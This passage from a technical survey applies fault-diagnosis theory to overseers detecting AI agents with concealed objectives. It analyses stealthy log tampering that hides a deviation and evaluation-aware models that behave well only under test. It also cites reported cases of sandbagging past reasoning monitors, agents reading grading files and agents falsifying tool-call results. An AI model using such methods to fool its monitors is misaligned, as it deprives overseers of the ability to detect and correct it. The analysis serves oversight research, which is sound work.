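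Tripakis and Rudie propose that each overseer answer "good", "bad" or "don't know" and never be wrong, and that at least one overseer know the answer after every run. For a fixed number of overseers, a program can check in polynomial time whether this requirement can be met. If it can, each overseer can use a finite automaton, although building that automaton may take much longer than the check.

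The problem can remain undecidable even with shorter reports. Yin lets each of two overseers send a single bit and fixes the office's rule in advance. An algorithm can decide whether suitable rules for the overseers exist if the office raises an alarm when at least one bit is 1, or only when both are, but no algorithm can decide this if the office raises an alarm when the two bits differ.

The proof uses the Thue word problem, which asks whether one word can turn into another through a finite list of two-way replacements, such as exchanging "ab" for "ba". No algorithm solves it in general. Yin builds a system that shows one word to each overseer and requires the following:

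- If both overseers see the same word, there must be no alarm, so both must assign the same bit to any given word.
- If the two words differ by one permitted replacement, there must be no alarm, so a replacement must never change the bit.
- For one particular pair of words there must be an alarm, so these two words must have different bits.

Suitable bits exist exactly when no series of replacements turns one word of that pair into the other. Yin then converts this system into one where an alarm means a fault has occurred.

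With the two decidable rules, changing a report from 0 to 1 can turn the alarm on but never off. When the alarm depends on a difference, the same change can do either, and the usual methods no longer work. An overseer has little reason to choose such a rule. The result also concerns only the search for a scheme. Once a designer has specified a finite automaton for each overseer, a program can combine them with the model and check whether the alarm works. Yin points out that if each overseer has limited memory, a program could in principle try every scheme.

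### Entries that arrive late or not at all

Overseers may share their log entries as they record them, but with a delay. *Distributed Fault Diagnosis in Discrete Event Systems with Transmission Delay Impairments* (Wang, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) describes an air heater with one monitor reading the temperature sensor and another reading the flow sensor. In a normal start, the air flow becomes regular before the temperature reaches its target. If the fan fails to start, the temperature reading can come first. Without communication, neither monitor can recognise the fault within three steps, because the faulty sequence "temperature, flow, flow" produces the same two logs as the normal sequence "flow, temperature, flow".

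If each monitor receives the other's readings within one step, the temperature monitor detects the fault at its own first reading, because any earlier flow reading would already have arrived. If the delay can be up to two steps, an earlier flow reading might still be in transit, so the temperature monitor cannot confirm the fault within three steps. The flow monitor can, because by its second reading it has received the temperature entry, whose timestamp shows that the temperature reading came first.

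Wang and colleagues define a form of diagnosability for any limit on the communication delay. If separate overseers can diagnose a system without communicating, the system has this property for every limit. Any system with the property can also be diagnosed from a single log. As the delay grows, the monitors end up like separate overseers who don't communicate. The test for the property uses state estimates and can take exponential time.

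Losing entries hinders detection more than delaying them does. In version A, if any entry for a copy can go missing, a deviating agent's log may match a normal one forever, and the system is no longer diagnosable. If at most k such entries in a row can go missing, the overseer recognises the deviation within 3k + 2 events, or 11 events for k = 3. If each entry goes missing independently with probability 10%, endless loss has probability zero and the system is A-diagnosable.

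Numbering the entries before they are sent can undo much of this damage. In version A, a normal agent's write is always numbered one higher than the read before it. If exactly one number is missing between a read and a write, the missing entry must be a copy.

### Records that someone can alter

An agent with access to its own log, or anyone who controls the route to the overseer, may alter entries deliberately, whereas loss is accidental. Lin, Lafortune and Wang model this in *Diagnosability and Attack Detection for Discrete Event Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2024) by marking some recorded events as compromised. Whenever a compromised event occurs, the attacker can replace its entry with any sequence from a given set. An empty sequence deletes the entry, and a longer one adds false entries. The set may depend on where in the model the event occurs, so the model can describe an agent that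 alters its log only after it has switched.

One run can now leave several different records. Let Φ(s) be the set of records that the overseer might receive after run s. Lin and colleagues call a system CA-diagnosable, where CA stands for "cyber-attack", if

(∃n) (∀s in L(G) that contains h) (∀t with st in L(G) and |t| ≥ n) (∀ω in L(G) with Φ(ω) ∩ Φ(st) ≠ ∅): ω contains h.

Thus no normal run may share even one possible record with a run in which at least n events have followed the deviation.

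The test for this property replaces every compromised transition in the model with a small automaton that produces all the sequences the attacker could substitute, then applies the ordinary diagnosability test to the extended model. This method has been proved correct if the attacker can neither add nor remove the deviation event itself, and if the total number of entries the attacker adds or deletes is limited. Endless deletion breaks that limit, but a modeller can treat each deletion as an unrecorded version of the deleted event and use the concurrent composition, which still counts it as a step.

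The main example is a relay that should cut the power when the current in a line is too high. If the relay or the circuit breaker fails, the current sensor keeps reporting excess current instead of zero. An attacker can make the failure look like normal operation by replacing these readings with zeros, but an attacker who can only add a zero after each one cannot hide the failure, because the original readings remain.

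The table applies the definition to version A with r, w and c recorded. In each row, the attacker can choose whether to make the change each time the event occurs.

| What the attacker can do | Diagnosable | Whether the change shows |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | yes, within 2 events | – |
| delete c | no | never |
| delete w | yes, within 2 events | at the next read |
| show w as c | yes, within 3 events | at the next entry at the latest |
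| show c as w | yes, within 3 events | at the next entry |
| delete w, and show c as w | no | not if the attacker makes both changes in each round |

When the attacker can show a write as a copy, a normal agent's log may contain a c, so the old alarm would sound for normal agents too. The overseer needs a new alarm that sounds when a read is followed by two entries that are not reads, because only a deviating agent takes two more steps before reading again. The same alarm works if the attacker shows copies as writes, because it depends on the number of entries after a read and not on whether they are labelled as writes or copies.

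The last row combines two changes that are each harmless on their own. The log records a deviating agent's copy as a write and omits its real write, so it looks exactly like a normal agent's log. An overseer therefore has to test all the compromised entries together.

Lin and colleagues also show that a diagnosable system stays diagnosable under attack if runs that would otherwise leave different records can never leave the same one. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since an attack can violate it by hiding only differences that have nothing to do with the deviation.

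They derive a simpler rule: no two different events may have a replacement in common. As stated, the rule is not safe when replacements vary in length. Suppose a normal run leaves a, a and then an endless row of c's, while a deviating run leaves b and then the same c's. If the attacker always replaces b with a, a, the two records become identical, although a and b have no replacement in common. The rule is safe if the attacker always replaces one entry with exactly one other.

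### When the alteration itself shows

An overseer can sometimes tell that someone has altered the log without knowing what the agent did. The simplest sign is a record that the unaltered system could never produce, such as two reads in a row in version A. Lin and colleagues also reduce the problem to diagnosis by adding an unobservable event to the model after every alteration and testing whether the overseer always eventually recognises that event.

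An attack is *stealthy* if the unaltered system could also produce every record that the attack can produce. Lin and colleagues prove that if the attacker can always leave an entry unchanged, the overseer can never detect any alteration in a stealthy attack, because every record is consistent with the attacker having changed nothing.

The proof fails if the attacker is forced to alter certain entries. Lin and colleagues give an example in which the attacker must double an entry at two points in the model. Every resulting record is possible in the unaltered system, but when this attacker is present, some of them can arise only through an alteration. The overseer can then detect every alteration. This exception is of little use in practice because the overseer must know that the attacker is there. An overseer who is unsure must also consider that the log may be untouched, which would explain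 any stealthy record.

### An overseer who trusts the corrupted log

Lin and colleagues assume that the overseer knows what the attacker can change and adapts the diagnosis to it. Kang, Seatzu and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Diagnosis of Discrete Event Systems Under Attack*, examine an overseer who keeps using the ordinary diagnoser. The attacker can insert some kinds of entry in the record and erase others. For every possible attack, Kang and colleagues compute two diagnoses, one from the true record and one from the corrupted record. Each can be "normal", "faulty" or "uncertain".

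An attack is harmful if the true record would prove the fault but the corrupted one leads to a verdict of "normal" or "uncertain". To find the stealthy attacks, the method removes every combination in which the overseer would see an impossible record, and every combination from which the attacker could not avoid producing one later. A stealthy and harmful attack exists exactly when a harmful combination remains.

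In one example, the attacker can erase c and insert b. Erasing a single c turns the record a, c, c into a, c, which leaves the overseer uncertain. One more c reveals the fault, so this attack only delays detection. If the attacker erases the c and inserts a b, the record a, c, d becomes a, b, d. The overseer then concludes that no fault has occurred, and later entries never correct the mistake.

Detection may still be possible when a harmful attack in this sense exists, because the attack may only delay detection, or the overseer may be able to avoid the attack by adapting the diagnosis. Even if no attack is both stealthy and harmful, an attacker who is willing to be noticed could erase every entry that would expose the agent. The overseer would then know that someone had altered the log, but not whether the agent had deviated.

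Kang and colleagues treat a false alarm as wrong but not dangerous. That may suit a machine that someone can inspect. With agents, forged evidence against a normal agent can also do serious harm, for example if it leads an overseer to shut down a system that people depend on.

The calculation also takes more computing power because it tracks pairs of state estimates, whereas Lin and colleagues' test only searches for pairs of matching runs in the extended model.

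### Which entries detection can rest on

Both approaches imply that an overseer can rely only on differences between normal and deviating agents that survive every alteration the attacker can make. To apply this design rule, the overseer can delete all the compromised events from its list and run the ordinary diagnosability test on the rest. If the system passes, it is diagnosable whatever the attacker does to the compromised entries, because the overseer can ignore them. This assumes that the attacker cannot forge entries of the remaining kinds.

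If the system fails, whether a deviation can be detected depends on how the attacker can alter the record. An attacker who can delete every compromised entry can make any two runs look alike if they differ only in those entries, so the deviation can stay hidden. A weaker attacker may leave evidence. In version A, for example, reads and writes alone do not expose a deviating agent, but an attacker who can only relabel copies as writes still leaves one extra entry in each round.

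Extra logs help only if they preserve a difference that the attacker could otherwise remove. In version A, a second log of reads adds nothing, because both kinds of agent read in the same way. A second log of copies is useful if the attacker cannot reach it, for example because it is kept on the backup disk. If both logs pass through the same compromised channel, the attacker can delete both entries. If the evidence is the order of events, as with requests and actions, the second log also needs reliable timestamps.

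Processing the same entries again does not help either. Lin and colleagues consider a *helper*, who may alter entries to make a deviation easier to recognise. They prove, under the same conditions as for their test, that a helper who sees no more than the overseer cannot make an undiagnosable system diagnosable. A helper who sees an additional event can make it diagnosable without passing that event on. In their example, the helper changes one entry depending on whether a hidden event has already occurred, which lets the overseer distinguish the two runs without the event ever appearing in its log. This could reconcile detection with privacy if the overseer can trust the helper.

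The overseer may not know in advance which kind of entry an attacker can alter. In the earlier example, the agent had three deviations, each producing two of the three events c, n and u. The sufficient set that took the fewest resources to record was {c, u}, but if an attacker can delete the entries for c, deviation 1 stays hidden. Recording all three events protects against the deletion of any one of them, because each deviation still leaves another kind of entry, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can also forge that remaining kind. A log that contains only c could then come from a normal agent with forged entries, or from deviation 1 with the entries for n deleted. To tell these cases apart, the overseer would need three kinds of entry for each deviation, so that at least two remain after a deletion while a forger can produce only one.

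## Agents whose behaviour model is not known

Almost every detection guarantee described so far assumes that the overseer has a correct finite model of the agent, covering both its normal behaviour and its behaviour after a deviation. Engineers can write such a model for a valve or a pump, but nobody can list every normal action of a language-model agent, and listing every way it could pursue a concealed objective is harder still.

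### One missing transition

Version A with c recorded is diagnosable within two events. Suppose, however, that real normal agents occasionally make a backup copy in N1 and then write as usual. The model lacks the transition for this copy, N1 –c→ N1. After r and c, the overseer's estimate is still {D2}, so the alarm sounds for a normal agent. If normal agents make a backup in one round in a thousand, about 63% of them will set off the alarm within 1,000 rounds.

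Suppose instead that the model lacks a transition the agent can make, D1 –w→ D0, in which a deviating agent writes without copying. The agent can then deviate forever while reading and writing like a normal one, and the overseer will still rely on a proof that every deviation will be detected within two events. The overseer will also wrongly conclude that the agent was normal when it read, because in the model only an agent that was normal during a read can write directly after it.

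The overseer can detect some errors in the model, because the estimate becomes empty when no run of the model fits the record. The record r, c, w, r, w empties the estimate, because the first copy leaves only deviated states, and a deviating agent in the model cannot write again without another copy. But the record doesn't show which transition is missing from the model. A normal agent that made one backup could have produced this record, and so could a deviating agent that copied once and then skipped a copy. A deviating agent that never copies would not make the estimate empty.

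The diagnosability test is fast enough to repeat on many altered models. Version A could be missing any of 34 transitions, counting only those labelled r, w or c that connect existing states within the same mode. Adding any one of these leaves the system diagnosable, with three exceptions: the two transitions above and D0 –r→ D2, which also lets a deviating agent skip the copy.

The old alarm may no longer work even if the system passes the test again. For example, if a normal copy leads from N1 to N0, the system remains diagnosable, but the overseer must wait for a write after the copy before it can be certain. The check also misses anything that needs a new state, such as a tool the modeller did not know the agent had.

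A more cautious modeller could build a grey-box model that includes every behaviour they cannot rule out, but the extra runs can remove all of the overseer's certainty. Version A, for example, becomes opaque when both of the missing transitions above are added.

### Models built from data

Yin notes that opacity theory mostly relies on an explicit model, which may be unavailable, inaccurate or impractical to build for a large system. An observer without such a model might combine old datasets with live observations, and Yin lists a theory of this case as an open problem.

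For systems with continuous quantities such as position or temperature, researchers can sometimes use data instead of a full model to show that the system stays opaque. They look for a *barrier certificate*, a function whose properties guarantee opacity. The certificate is only a sufficient condition, so failing to find one leaves the question open. These methods are for systems usually described by differential equations, and they do not carry over directly to a log of reads, copies and writes.

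For an agent that works on files, an overseer can at least use old logs to bound how often normal agents take an action that the logs don't contain. If agents known to be normal complete n independent rounds without a copy, the overseer can be 95% confident that their true rate of copying is below about 3/n. After 3,000 such rounds, normal agents might still copy once in a thousand rounds, and at that rate 63% of them would set off a false alarm within 1,000 rounds. To show with the same confidence that this figure is below 1%, the overseer would need about 300,000 rounds without a copy, and future work would have to resemble the work in the logs.

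Deviating transitions missing from the model are harder to find from recorded runs. Logs of normal agents contain no deviating runs, and an agent with a concealed objective does not label its deviating runs as such. Experimenters can train agents to deviate and record their behaviour, but these recordings are only examples, and diagnosability must hold for every deviating run. Data can therefore reduce false alarms, but cannot by themselves prove that every deviation will be detected.

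### Indistinguishability results for language models

Several researchers derive limits directly from what an evaluator sees, without a transition model. Their proofs use the familiar argument that if two cases leave the same record, no evaluator can tell them apart. Such a limit applies to a real system only if the two cases leave the same record in that system.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) cites the original work on diagnosability and applies this reasoning to fabricated answers. In its first theorem, a model receives only a question, such as what a Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study. The study exists in one possible world but not in another. An honest model must give the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε in the first world and decline to answer with probability at least 1 − ε in the second. Because the model receives the same question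 in both worlds, its response probabilities are the same in both. The probabilities of answering correctly and of declining would therefore add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which exceeds 1 when ε < 0.5, so no model can then meet both requirements.

The proof is valid, but it holds the model fixed while the world changes. A real model is trained on text written in its own world, so that text can mention the study only if the study exists.

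The second theorem allows the model to look things up and considers a supervisor who rewards its answers but cannot practically check a plausible fabrication. The theorem explicitly assumes that the supervisor sees the same thing in both worlds. The supervisor therefore gives the same reward in both, so training cannot teach the model to treat them differently. Mason and Anand describe their formal results as conditional. The limit holds for any system that meets the condition, but the proof does not establish that any real system does.

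Their measurements suggest that real systems meet it only roughly. They asked four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters 200 questions, half of which had no true answer. They measured each signal by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random good answer above a random bad one, so 0.5 is chance. The best signal was token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, with an AUC of 0.757. No single feature of the text exceeded 0.70.

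An AUC close to 0.70 means that the texts of good and bad answers differ. The models' stated confidence had an AUC of only 0.28 to 0.36, because the models expressed more confidence when they fabricated. An overseer who treated higher stated confidence as a sign of fabrication would get an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72.

The next table shows the percentage of questions the system handled correctly when a judge could check only some of the answers. Without any checks, it handled 75.8% correctly. The column for random checks is calculated by assuming that each check corrects any error it finds.

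| Answers checked | Chosen at random | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% |

Entropy therefore adds 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points to what answer length already provides, but it is an unreliable sign of honesty. Mason and Anand at one point associate fabrication with low entropy, although their detector relies on fabrication having high entropy, and the signal reverses for invented citations. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next word, and an agent with a concealed objective need not be uncertain about anything it writes.

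*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) comes closer to the problem of concealed objectives. An evaluator observes an agent in a finite set of interactions, and the agent may notice cues that it is being tested. If two agents behave identically throughout the test but differently elsewhere, the test cannot show which one the evaluator has. The theorem assumes that such a pair exists, which is already most of its conclusion.

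To show that the assumption can hold, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply whenever a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently on prompts with the same meaning but no signal. This shows that someone can build such an agent, but not that ordinary training produces one.

The same work contains a bound that an evaluator can use. Let V be the largest difference between the probabilities of any action in testing and in deployment, and let I be the information, in nats, that the agent's cues carry about which of the two it is in. If testing and deployment are equally likely,

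V ≤ √(2I).

If the cues carry 0.005 nats, no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in deployment than in testing. Making tests resemble real work therefore limits how far an agent can change its behaviour. But the bound applies to average behaviour, so an agent could easily stay within it and still commit a single harmful act at a rare opportunity.

In an earlier result, partial observation affects how an agent learns, and not just how well an overseer can judge it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study training in which a human compares two runs by their logs and chooses the one that seems better. The human has some belief about what happened behind each log. Training then maximises a policy's apparent value, J_obs, instead of its true value, J. If E⁺ is the average amount by which the human overestimates a run and E⁻ the average amount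 by which the human underestimates one, then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose that no policy is both the best and the best-looking. Moving from the best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so E⁺ − E⁻ must rise. Either the human overestimates the agent more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the human underestimates it less because the agent gave up some real value to make a better impression, which they call overjustification.

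In one example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. If a log has no entry for one package, the agent may have skipped the installation or hidden a failure. A human who thinks hiding is unlikely will rate such logs too highly, and training will favour an agent that hides errors. The agent can learn to do this without a concealed objective, because its training rewards hiding errors.

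The theorem assumes that the apparent and true optima differ and shows what form the failure must then take. It does not show that partial observation always causes such failures. Lang and colleagues observed both forms in small simulations. When they built the human's beliefs into the training method, it found the best policy in three of four cases. In the fourth, two outcomes left the same log, so the human's choices revealed only the average value of the two.

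They also prove that if the human's choices leave no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the values inferred during training. A logical verdict is less robust, since one missing transition in version A turns a proof of deviation into a false alarm.

An overseer who cannot tell two cases apart may consider adding another monitor. *What Lies Beyond Perception* represents an evaluator as a partition of its possible inputs, which groups together the inputs it cannot tell apart. In one example, a judge reads worked solutions whose reasoning is either valid or flawed and whose final answer is a digit from 0 to 9. A judge who reads only the final answer sorts the 20 kinds of solution into ten groups of two. A second judge who also reads only the final answer adds nothing, however capable. A judge who reads only the reasoning sorts the solutions into two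 groups of ten, but together with the first judge can tell all 20 kinds apart.

An added monitor lets a group of monitors distinguish more pairs of inputs if and only if it separates some pair that all the others confuse. Separating such a pair is necessary for better detection but not sufficient. In version B, a monitor that measures how long each read takes would separate many runs, but it would not expose a deviating agent if normal agents' reads can take equally long.

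Partitions also show what an agent can hide if it controls one source of evidence, such as its written reasoning. The agent can pass off one situation as another exactly when the source it controls is the only one that would distinguish them. This result holds only if the evaluator compares the sources with one another and the agent cannot influence the other sources.

These proofs concern hidden capabilities, not hidden objectives. They assume that distinctions are exact, that the agent remembers nothing from one input to the next, and that the imitator can compute any reply its distinctions allow. Under these assumptions a perfect imitation of a weaker model cannot be detected, but real imitations have been far from perfect. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites an experiment by Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel (2025), in which models underperformed on purpose while a monitor read their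 reasoning and answers. The monitor approved 2–6% of the successful attempts to underperform when the models had no information about the monitor, and 16–36% when they did.

### What agent logs contain

A new source of records helps only if its entries contain the detail that separates the two cases. An agent's log of its own actions often lacks that detail. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a helper script that reads private keys and uploads them. The agent's log records only the command that started the script. A record of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, shows every file the script read and every host it contacted.

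Bühler and colleagues recorded system calls for 77 tasks, with three models and three runs of each task. Among the tasks in which all three runs passed the tests of the final result, the agent had done something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and had read the files used for grading in 7%. The recording did not measurably slow the agents.

A log can also record an action without enough detail to identify it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a log that shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data it returned. An observation map for this log gives every query the same label. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a certain field and every relevant entry lacks that field, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule. More entries of the same kind do not help. For example, if a rule requires a user's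 approval before each email, a log that does not record approvals cannot show whether the agent followed the rule, even if it contains every email in full.

They admit that this is not a deep result. But it has a practical advantage over the theorems about language models, because an overseer can check its condition by reading the log's format. Recording more detail need not add much delay. Nian and colleagues report a median added delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a program that checked each tool call in advance and recorded its arguments, result and approval decision.

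Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, measured how much such records improve detection. In their scheme, the company that provides an agent deposits money and promises that the agent will follow certain rules. If a user complains, a program checks the recorded tool calls and pays compensation for a proven violation. With ordinary records, the program found a violation in 451 of the 709 runs that contained one (63.6%). When the software around the agent also recorded events such as approvals in a structured form, the program found violations in 566 of those runs (79.8%). False alarms rose from 20 (6.7%) to 22 (7.4%) of the 298 runs without a violation.

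| Benchmark | Runs with violations | Found with ordinary records | Found with structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (agents under attack) | 427 | 399 (93%) | not measured; 399 used in the total |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) |
| ClawsBench (office tasks) | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) |

The whole improvement comes from τ³-bench, so the overall figures depend on the mix of benchmarks and greatly understate the effect on the customer-service tasks. The agents in τ³-bench had been asking for permission in ordinary conversation, and one of the changes gave them a tool that requests permission and records the answer as data. Outside AgentDojo, three language models decided by majority vote which runs contained a violation, and their verdict matched that of human annotators in 51 of 60 sampled runs.

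Most of the false alarms happened because the program could not use information given only in ordinary language. In one case, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address in the request. The program reported a violation because the address was not on its list of permitted recipients. Version A produces the same kind of false alarm when its model leaves out something normal agents do.

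Hua and colleagues assume that the recording software captures the agent's actions faithfully and that the agent cannot modify it, but they cite an incident that gives reason for caution. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated an attack by OpenAI agents on the platform Hugging Face. The agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed.

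All these studies of logs measure violations of stated rules or activity unrelated to a task, not concealed objectives. An agent can break a rule by mistake, and an agent with a concealed objective can follow every rule while someone is checking. The 79.8% is therefore not an estimate of how many agents with concealed objectives an overseer would find. To estimate that, experimenters would need agents whose objectives they already know, for example because they trained the agents to have them, and would have to test whether an overseer can identify those objectives from the log.
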